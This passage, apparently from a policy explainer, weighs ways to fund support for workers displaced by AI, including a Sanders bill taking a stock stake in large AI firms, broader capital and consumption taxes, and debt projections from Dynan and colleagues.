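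Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would impose a one-time tax, payable in stock, that would give the government half of every AI company with more than $200 million in annual sales. The government would use the returns to pay dividends to the public and fund services. The bill would raise a great deal if AI companies keep their value, but the government would be relying on the success of the companies whose products displaced the workers.

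### Taxing capital more broadly

Gordon and Patel would rather tax all capital income more effectively, wherever AI's gains end up. Congress could raise the corporate and capital gains rates, or end the rule that lets heirs avoid tax on gains made before they inherited an asset. They also mention a broad consumption tax, which owners of capital would pay when they spent their profits. Displaced workers would pay it too. If someone spent their whole $600 benefit, a 5 percent tax would take about $29 of it.

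In Dynan and colleagues' harshest scenario, if all the gains go to capital and are taxed at the 15 percent rate, federal debt after thirty years is 49 percentage points of GDP lower than it would be without AI. If the same income were taxed at the 25.9 percent rate, debt would be 94 points lower, and smaller relative to the economy than it is today. No published estimate for a tax on AI alone comes close to that.

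Higher capital taxes can discourage investment, and owners can put off capital gains tax for years by not selling. Most of the money would therefore come too late for the first year of a shock, so the government would have to borrow to pay for that year's support. Borrowing is easier to defend if Congress has already passed the taxes that will repay the debt.
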